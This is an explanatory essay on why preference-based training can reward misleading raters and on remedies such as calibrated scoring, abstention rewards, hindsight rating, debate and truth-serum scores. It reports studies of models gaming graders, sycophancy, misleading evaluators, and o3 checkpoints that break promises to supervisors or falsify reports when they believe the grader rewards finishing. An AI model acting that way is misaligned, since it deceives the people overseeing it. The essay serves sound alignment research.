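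Even on the training questions, an honest model can come very close to the highest reward. In the earlier example, where a fifth of the questions mislead raters, an honest policy's win rate is about 10 percentage points lower than that of a policy that predicts the raters. If only one question in 1,000 were misleading, the gap would be about 0.05 percentage points. Training might never close so small a gap, and a modest KL penalty could outweigh it. The theorem therefore matters most when the reward makes frequent, predictable mistakes and training runs are long.

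The theorem also assumes that the model's answer doesn't influence anything else that affects its reward, so the evaluator's verdict can't depend on reading the answer. Wen and colleagues' evaluators read the model's arguments and became worse at judging because of them. The theorem covers models that repeat mistakes their evaluator would have made anyway, but not models that persuade the evaluator to make new ones.

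The second theorem is about an evaluator who makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere. Suppose a model learns to say whether pieces of code are correct, using labels from an engineer who is right about every training example but would miss subtler bugs. Until the model encounters such a bug, it gets the same reward for reporting the truth as for predicting the engineer's label. If a training method does not favor one capable model over another, it may therefore produce one that predicts the engineer's labels.

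The word "may" is important in this theorem, which rules out a guarantee of honesty based on behaviour alone but does not establish how often training goes wrong. Indifference means that, for all the developer knows, training could produce either model. Real training starts from a particular model and changes it in small steps, so one of the two could be much easier to reach.

### Does the model have to want reward?

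The case against expecting deception starts with the fact that a reward is a number that determines which behaviour the training algorithm strengthens. If a model gets a high reward by recalling a fact and explaining it clearly, training strengthens recall and clear explanation, and the model doesn't need to know that a reward exists. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) accept this point in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, citing a 2022 argument by Alex Turner that models can get high rewards without representing reward.

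The argument is quite strong when applied to a failing preference reward. In the example where a fifth of the questions are misleading, honesty is rewarded on the other four fifths, so most of the training reinforces it. To deceive raters on the rest, a model would have to recognise each misleading question, know the true answer and withhold it. Training may more easily change what the model believes about those subjects. The result would be a generally honest model with some extra misconceptions.

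Wen and colleagues used a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to look for signs that the model was producing a wrong program. This kind of probe had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code when given a trigger. On the model trained with ordinary RLHF, it was not much better than guessing. Perhaps that model did not internally represent its answers as misleading, although a probe can also fail because it detects the wrong signal.

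If the argument is right, a failed incentive test is poor evidence that training will produce a model that tries to deceive. But the test doesn't depend on the model having goals, because reinforcing habits is enough to make highly rewarded false answers more common. If raters' opinions change, a model that has only learned habits will keep giving the same answers, whereas a model that has learned to pursue raters' approval will change them.

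#### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI used this difference as a test. They call a model *reward-seeking* to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. The grader is the automated process that scores the model's outputs.

Researchers changed models' beliefs about what graders and users prefer by fine-tuning the models on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. One copy of a model learned that the grader prefers one style of Python code and that users prefer the opposite style. A second copy learned the reverse. If both copies write in the style they believe the grader prefers, they are siding with the grader over users. The documents had to describe both preferences because a model that learned only the grader's might assume that users share it, and follow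 it to be helpful.

Before relying on this method, the researchers tested it on three versions of gpt-oss-120b: one they had trained to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method mostly identified the right party, but the version trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of the four coding tests.

They then tested four checkpoints, or saved versions, from a capabilities-focused training run of OpenAI's o3 with no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later checkpoints sided more with the grader when its preferences conflicted with those of users, OpenAI's leadership or EU law. Their choices changed little in conflicts that did not involve the grader. This makes it less likely that later checkpoints simply absorbed the documents better, since that should have affected every conflict.

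Another test was about honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could then complete its coding task only by breaking that promise.

| Checkpoint | Promises broken if the grader rewards finishing the task and leadership wants honesty | Promises broken if the grader rewards honesty and leadership wants the task finished |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

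On a log-odds scale, the gap between the two beliefs grew from about 0.7 to 4.2. The same pattern appeared in a task where the model could falsify a report to regulators. The late checkpoint already broke its promise nearly 87% of the time before it read any documents, so believing that the grader rewards finishing the task did not make it less honest. The large change came from believing that the grader rewards honesty. That honesty could disappear if the model stopped believing that a grader was checking.

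The trend was clear on two of the four main coding tests but mixed on the other two. On separate tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, the early and late checkpoints hardly differed. Both reasoned openly about the grader in 30% to 32% of runs and took actions aimed at it in 39% to 42%. The grader in the documents was a program that scores code, so the experiment doesn't directly show how a model trained on pairwise preferences would treat its raters.

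*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) applied the method to Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards, and found no such increase. This was a project for a training course and covered only one model, but it suggests that such training does not automatically produce reward-seeking. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes current models as routinely taking unintended actions to score well, though still somewhat incoherently.

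#### When a general strategy beats local habits

The variety of the training tasks might explain why some models become reward-seeking and others don't. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to argue that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. In the model, with enough variety, reward-seeking can become dominant even if it starts out very rare. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning, so that researchers can test such explanations quantitatively.

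A simplified calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose training covers K subjects equally over 1,000 batches. On each subject, a local habit and a general strategy earn the same reward, and every batch that reinforces one of them adds 0.01 to the logarithm of its weight. The local habit starts out 1,000 times as common. Every batch reinforces the general strategy, which gains 10 in total, but each local habit gains only 10/K. The final odds of the general strategy against a local habit are therefore

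(1/1,000) · exp(10 · (1 − 1/K)).

With one subject, the odds stay at 1 to 1,000. With two, they rise to about 1 to 7, and with ten, to about 8 to 1. The calculation assumes that the general strategy transfers perfectly between subjects and that its gains don't shrink as it spreads, so the exact numbers mean little.

A model trained on a preference reward can do well on every subject by predicting what raters will approve of, while memorising a misconception helps it on only one. More varied comparisons could therefore favour a policy that predicts its raters, even though variety is normally a sensible way to stop a model from learning narrow tricks.

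But honesty is also a general strategy, so variety favours it over local habits too. Whether honesty or predicting the raters spreads faster depends on how common each is at the start and how much reward each gets. In the example with the misleading fifth, predicting the raters gets more reward, so a long training run favours it.

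## Changing the feedback so that truth pays best

If raters make predictable mistakes, training longer only makes the policy better at predicting them. So a developer who wants truthful answers has to change the feedback. The developer can check answers against known outcomes, give raters more information before they choose, compare several reports when nobody knows the answer, or reward facts separately from style. Each approach requires some knowledge that an ordinary comparison does not.

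### Paying on checked outcomes

A reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one favours the most probable answer, but it also favours guessing over admitting ignorance and gives the policy no reason to reveal how sure it is. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, address this by having the model state a confidence q along with its answer. If X is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

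R = X − (q − X)².

The first term rewards accuracy, and the second is the penalty from the quadratic score. One might worry that a policy could avoid the penalty by giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating a confidence of zero. Let p be the probability that the chosen answer is correct. The expected reward is then

p − p(1 − p) − (q − p)² = p² − (q − p)².

For any answer, the best confidence to state is p, the probability that the answer is right, which gives an average reward of p². This rises with p, so the policy does best by choosing the answer it thinks most likely to be right and stating its actual confidence. A best guess with a 40% chance of being right gets an average reward of 0.16, while a deliberately wrong answer gets 0.

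Other proper scoring rules don't always have this property. The logarithmic score charges −log q for a correct answer and −log(1 − q) for a wrong one. It also makes honest confidence the best report, but the expected reward at that report becomes

p + p · log p + (1 − p) · log(1 − p).

At p = 0.4 this is −0.27, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0. A policy would gain by being wrong on purpose whenever its best guess had less than about a 65% chance of being right. Multiplying the reward for correctness by five lowers this threshold to about 2%, but no finite reward removes the problem.

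Damani and colleagues prove a general condition. If λ is the reward for a correct answer and S(q, X) is the penalty from a proper scoring rule, more probable answers never earn less, provided that

S(p, 1) − S(p, 0) ≤ λ for every p.

The expected reward changes with p at the rate λ − (S(p, 1) − S(p, 0)), so the condition keeps that rate from turning negative. For the quadratic penalty, the difference S(p, 1) − S(p, 0) is 1 − 2p, which never exceeds 1. For the logarithmic penalty, it is log((1 − p)/p), which grows without limit as p approaches zero. The quadratic version can also fail if λ is below 1. With λ at 0.5, an honest answer with a 25% chance of being right receives an expected reward of −0.06, less than a deliberate error receives.

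The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B with this reward and compared it with the same model trained on correctness alone. One training set was HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several paragraphs. The researchers removed some of the relevant paragraphs. The other training set was a collection of maths problems. The calibration error in the table is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence.

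| Training and test questions | Accuracy, correctness reward only | Accuracy, with quadratic score | Calibration error, correctness reward only | Calibration error, with quadratic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 63.0% | 62.1% | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| Maths | 72.9% | 72.7% | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| Trained on HotpotQA, tested on six other sets | 53.9% | 56.2% | 0.46 | 0.21 |

The better calibration came with almost no loss of accuracy. But on unfamiliar subjects, stated confidence was still off by 21 percentage points, and the model sometimes gave high confidence to contradictory answers. A separate classifier that predicted whether the ordinary model was right did nearly as well, with errors of 0.07 on HotpotQA and 0.24 on the other sets, but it required a second large model.

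#### Paying for "I don't know"

*TruthRL* doesn't use stated probabilities. It gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. A guess with probability p of being right gets an average reward of p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, so guessing has a higher average reward than abstaining when p is above 50%. If the reward for abstaining is s instead of 0, the threshold is (1 + s)/2.

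The paper reports experiments with several values of s, using Llama 3.1 8B on CRAG, a set of factual questions, in which the model could read retrieved documents. The shares of right answers and some of the abstention figures below are calculated from other numbers in the paper.

| Reward for abstaining | Confidence at which guessing pays | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0% | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
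| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

The model abstained more often as the threshold rose, as the calculation predicts. Raising the reward for abstaining from −1 to 0 halved the errors and reduced correct answers by fewer than four points. An RLHF baseline got 52.7% right and 39.7% wrong. The paper favors a reward of 0 because it gives the largest difference between right and wrong answers, but that measure weights errors and correct answers equally. The last row might better suit a service that answers questions about drug doses.

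The checker matters as much as the reward values. When *TruthRL* replaced its AI checker with a simple rule-based one, the model abstained on about 96% of questions and got essentially none right, probably because fixed rules reject correct answers in unexpected wording. Suppose a checker accepts a correct answer with probability t and marks everything else wrong. An answer with probability p of being correct then earns 2tp − 1 on average, so answering beats abstaining only when p is above 1/(2t). If the checker misses half of all correct answers, answering never beats abstaining, even when the policy is certain.

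Scoring answers against checked outcomes comes closest to giving truthful answers the highest reward. But it requires an answer key or waiting until the answer is known, and the resulting honesty may not extend to questions nobody can check.

### Giving raters more information

A developer can keep pairwise comparisons but give raters a reference answer, a search tool or more time. The benefit depends on how accurate this makes them on the questions they would otherwise get wrong. In the earlier example where a fifth of the questions are misleading, a tool that made raters perfect on the ordinary questions would raise their overall accuracy from 80% to 84%, but it would not change the policy's incentive to deceive them on the misleading ones.

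Suppose the tool instead settles a share m of the comparisons on misleading questions, and the policy can't tell which ones. Raters are then right on those questions with probability 0.2 + 0.8m, up from 0.2, and the honest answer earns the highest reward once m exceeds 37.5%. A developer with a limited fact-checking budget should therefore spend it on the questions where raters are most likely to share a mistake, and needs some idea of which questions those are.

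#### Judging after the consequences

Under ordinary RLHF, the rater has to predict whether advice will turn out well, and the advice itself can distort that prediction. For example, a chatbot that falsely says a television has 8K resolution makes the purchase look better than it is. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) have the rater compare answers after seeing what happened next, when some bad advice becomes obvious. Once the rater has seen the television's real resolution, the false claim no longer improves the answer's rating.

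Waiting for real consequences would be slow and sometimes harmful, so Liang and colleagues simulated them. In their main experiments, Llama 3.1 70B played a shopper who talked to a chatbot, decided what to buy, learned how the purchase turned out and then chose the better of two such interactions. The training signal was still a pairwise preference, and only its timing and the information behind it changed.

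They then tested two trained versions of Llama 3 8B with 200 people, who asked a chatbot about products with hidden features and decided whether to buy. In the table, true utility is −1 for a product that fails the buyer's requirement and 0 for buying nothing. For a suitable product, it is the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid.

| Measure | Trained on immediate judgements | Trained on judgements after the outcome |
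|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Right after the conversation, people liked the two chatbots about equally, so an ordinary comparison would have given the developer little reason to choose the better one. The improvement also extended beyond shopping. On a hallucination benchmark, the average score was 0.44 before training, 0.43 after training on immediate judgements and 0.50 after training on delayed ones.

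The method depends on what the outcome reveals. In the human study, people who bought nothing received no further information, so they would not have discovered that a chatbot had wrongly put them off a good product. Many factual errors have no visible consequences. For example, a person can believe the wrong date for a battle for years without noticing.

Simulating outcomes can also reward false answers, because the simulator may be wrong. Liang and colleagues argue that even an imperfect simulation removes the incentive to mislead the rater, as long as the simulated outcome doesn't depend on what the chatbot said. But if the simulator wrongly treats a harmless food as poisonous, the simulated person who eats it will fall ill, and a policy that can predict this gets a higher reward for repeating the error. Like a judge that is a copy of the policy, a simulator that is a copy would add no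 new information.

#### Debate and critique

In a debate, two AI systems argue for different answers and a judge picks the winner. This is meant to make a false answer harder to defend, because an equally capable opponent can point out its flaws. Carro, Mester and colleagues tested this in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), using 507 human judges and a range of AI judges. The questions were about ten little-known developments in science and technology, and about half the human judges started with a false general belief about the topic. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 defended a true statement and another defended a false one, each in three short turns.

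| Human judges | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Questioning one adviser, assigned either answer | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Group vote after a debate, weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The single adviser resembles ordinary RLHF, in which one model argues for its answer unopposed. An earlier experiment, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), found a smaller gain, with debate raising accuracy on claims about COVID-19 from 63.2% to 70.1%. Debate helped people who doubted the scientific consensus as much as those who accepted it.

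These gains are useful, but 57.6% accuracy is not far above the 50% that guessing would give. If judges were equally accurate on every question, a policy that was 90% sure of an answer would win 56% of its comparisons by giving it. The reward would favour honesty, but so weakly that the KL penalty or some unrelated preference could outweigh it. Verdicts given with at least 85% confidence were more reliable, with 75% correct, but they made up only 28% of all verdicts.

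AI judges benefited less consistently. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. The small open model Gemma 3 4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Carro and colleagues also instructed AI judges to start from a false belief about the topic, the case that matters most for the incentive. Debate then raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 3.5% to 20.2%, the largest improvement among the proprietary models, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 13.1% to 8.1%. Even at 20.2% accuracy, a policy that recognised such a judge would get more reward by defending the false answer.

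Their review of earlier experiments suggests that results were mixed partly because debate can reveal little unless the debaters know something the judge doesn't. Debate has helped most when the debaters could read a source that the judge could not. When they had no such advantage, it did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

Those experiments measured judges, but training also pushes models to find arguments that fool them. In the maths experiment described earlier, Kenton and colleagues also trained the policy in a debate against a critic, with the same weaker judge deciding between them. Accuracy peaked higher than with the judge alone and, more importantly, stayed high as training continued. However, the critic needed limits, because without them it too could learn to exploit the judge's errors. The researchers could see this happening because they had an answer key for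 the maths problems. Without one, a developer would find it much harder to tell whether a critic was exposing errors or inventing them.

### Comparing several reports when nobody knows the answer

Some questions have no answer key, no visible consequence and no rater who knows more than the policy. A developer can still collect several answers to such a question and reward each one based on how it compares with the others. The simplest method rewards answers that match the majority, but this reinforces any mistake that most respondents share.

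The Bayesian truth serum, which Dražen Prelec introduced in 2004, rewards answers that are more common than people expected. Each respondent gives an answer and also predicts how the others will answer. The score for an answer is

log(actual share of that answer / predicted share of that answer),

where the predicted share is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions. A second term penalises predictions that are far from the actual shares, so respondents have a reason to predict carefully. If 45% of a group say "true" and the group predicted 30%, "true" scores log(0.45/0.30) = 0.41 even though most people said "false". A minority can therefore earn more than the majority.

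Honesty is rewarded because a person's own opinion is evidence of what others think. Suppose that on half of all questions 80% of respondents lean towards "true", and on the other half 40% do. Someone who leans towards "true" should think the first kind of question is twice as likely as the second, so they expect 67% of the group to say "true". Someone who leans towards "false" expects 50%. If everybody answers and predicts honestly, the scores in a large group are as follows.

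| Share who lean towards "true" | Score for saying "true" | Score for saying "false" |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.24 | −0.59 |
| 40% | −0.34 | 0.34 |

A respondent who leans towards "true" expects to earn 0.05 by answering "true" and −0.28 by answering "false". One who leans towards "false" expects to earn 0.11 by answering "false" and −0.19 by answering "true". Both expect to earn more by reporting the answer they lean towards, and this doesn't require anyone to know the correct answer.

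The calculation works only if respondents share a common prior, meaning that before they consider their own opinions, they agree on how likely each pattern of answers is. A respondent with unusual beliefs about the rest of the group might expect to gain by lying.

#### Using the truth serum against sycophancy

*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* applies this score to 64 answers that one model gives to the same question. A common prior is plausible because the answers come from the same weights and prompt. The user states an opinion in the prompt, and an answer that simply follows it is like a respondent's report of "false" when they lean towards "true". The paper proves that in a large enough group, such an answer has a lower expected reward than an honest one. This holds even if some of the other answers are sycophantic, provided that the predictions account for the sycophancy.

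The main experiment used SmolLM3-3B and 1,000 true-or-false questions. The user's opinion changed the model's answer on 23% of test questions before training and 4% afterwards. With the opinion present, training raised accuracy from 80% to 93%. On this model, training with the truth serum gave results similar to training on the correct answers.

The results on other models were weaker. Of four more small models, only Phi-3 showed a clear reduction on these questions, and only with one of two prompts. The researchers also chose that version of Phi-3 by looking at the correct answers, because their normal procedure had selected a version that always gave the same answer, which kept it from changing its answer to please a user but did not make it honest.

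It is also unclear whether the theory explains the successes. Rewarding only the predictions reduced sycophancy nearly as much as the full score, although that part of the reward doesn't depend on the answer. A variant with a stronger theoretical guarantee for small groups did not reduce sycophancy at all. The method also takes about 80 times as much computation as fine-tuning on labelled examples, and one such fine-tuning method lowered the share of changed answers to 1%.

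Agreement can be uninformative in several ways. If all 64 answers follow the user and all predict that the others will do the same, each scores zero, and training does not push the model away from this pattern. The score is also the same if every respondent reports the opposite of what it believes, so honest reporting is the more likely result only if the model starts out honest. Most importantly, the group's opinions all come from one model, so if that model believes a misconception, honest reports will repeat it. The paper acknowledges that its reward would preserve the error.

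#### Reports from different models

Using different models can help if they make different mistakes. In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) reward an answer for helping a third model, called the expert, predict what another model will say. If reading the answer raises the probability the expert gives to the other model's answer from 40% to 60%, the reward is log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41. When all participants share a prior, honest answers form an equilibrium, meaning that no participant gains by changing strategy alone, and no other equilibrium gives anyone a higher reward. Qiu and colleagues also prove an approximate version for participants with different priors, as long as there are many participants and their priors come from the same population.

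Training with an expert of only 0.135 billion parameters restored most of the truthfulness that an 8-billion-parameter model had lost when earlier fine-tuning made it deceptive. Ordinary AI judges did worse than guessing at assessing deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size. A weak expert can apparently detect that honest answers are consistent with each other even if it couldn't answer the questions itself.

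How reliably agreement among models identifies correct answers depends on which errors the models share. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), several models helped choose among 12 candidate solutions to each problem, and their agreement picked correct ones more reliably than a single AI checker did. The paper attributes the gain to differences between the models' errors, and the limit on that gain to the errors they share. *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026) studied groups of small models that exchange views and found that some groups confidently agreed on false claims. A developer can test for shared errors on questions with known answers, but has to assume that the result also holds for questions without known answers.

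### Rewarding facts and style separately

Comparisons remain useful for tone, clarity and helpfulness, where a rater's opinion is often what the developer wants to know. One obvious plan is to keep them for those qualities and add a separate reward for factual accuracy:

total reward = preference score + w · (1 if the claim is correct, 0 if it is not).

The weight w sets how much accuracy counts. Let D be the amount by which the preference score favours the false answer. If the policy knows which answer is true, the false one still pays best whenever

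D > w.

Uncertainty makes the requirement stricter. If the policy gives "yes" a probability of p, the factual part favours "yes" by w(2p − 1) on average. When raters prefer "no" by D, answering "yes" therefore pays only if

p > 1/2 + D/(2w).

In the example where 70% of raters believe "no", D is 0.85, with the following effect.

| Weight on factual accuracy | Confidence at which "yes" pays best |
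|---|---|
| 0.5 | never |
| 1 | 92% |
| 2 | 71% |
| 10 | 54% |

A larger weight brings the threshold closer to 50%, but the threshold never reaches 50% while raters lean one way. The developer also has to allow for the largest gap the policy might find, because the average gap can be misleading. In the earlier example of a user's misconception, corrections scored higher on average, but the most fluent defences of the misconception scored 1.5 points more than any correction, so the factual weight would have to exceed 1.5. OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update describes a similar problem with combined rewards.

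The penalty for agreement described earlier is a narrower version of the same idea. The corrections based on the judge's rule or the raters' beliefs don't need such a weight, but they require accurate knowledge of that rule or those beliefs.

#### Limiting what style can earn

One way to avoid an arbitrary weight is to give the preference reward only to answers that pass the factual check. A correct answer earns 1 plus a style score s, and a wrong one earns nothing. An answer that is certain to be wrong gets zero reward, however much raters like it. If an answer has probability p of being correct, its expected reward is p(1 + s), so style can still matter. An answer with a 40% chance of being right and a style score of 1 has an expected reward of 0.8, compared with 0.6 for an answer with a 60% chance and a style score of 0. If the policy can write every answer equally well, s is the same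 for all of them, and the answer most likely to be correct has the highest expected reward. But if raters give a popular claim a higher style score because they mistakenly believe it, their mistake again affects the reward.

The closest experimental evidence comes from *TruthRL*, which added a score for the quality of the model's reasoning to its factual reward. Adding the two rewards raised the reasoning score from 56.6 to 59.1 but lowered the difference between right and wrong answers from 37.2 to 36.1 points. Giving the reasoning reward only for correct answers lowered both measures, to 55.1 and 35.6. These changes are small, but good reasoning tends to accompany correct answers, so rewarding a preference that conflicts with the facts could do more harm.

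For longer answers, the reward also needs a rule for counting claims. Rewarding each correct claim encourages the policy to add trivial ones, while rewarding the share of claims that are correct encourages it to leave out anything doubtful. Under the second rule, an answer with one claim that is 99% likely to be true would score higher on average than an answer with ten useful claims that are each 95% likely. Claims that nobody can check receive no reward from the factual part, so only the preference score applies to them.

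| Remedy | Knowledge required | Remaining failure |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness plus a quadratic score for confidence | The correct answer to each training question | Stated confidence can be far off on unfamiliar subjects |
| Rewards of 1, 0 and −1 | The correct answer, and a checker that recognises it in any wording | Every question gets the same 50% threshold, whatever an error would cost |
| Judging after the consequences | What happened to the user, or an accurate simulation of it | Nobody notices errors without visible effects |
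| Debate or critique | Debaters who know more than the judge | The false side wins where the judge is predictably wrong |
| Bayesian truth serum | Several answers and predictions from respondents with a common prior | Respondents share the same false belief |
| Separate rewards for facts and style | Checked claims, and a limit on how far raters may favour a false one | The preference gap exceeds the factual reward |
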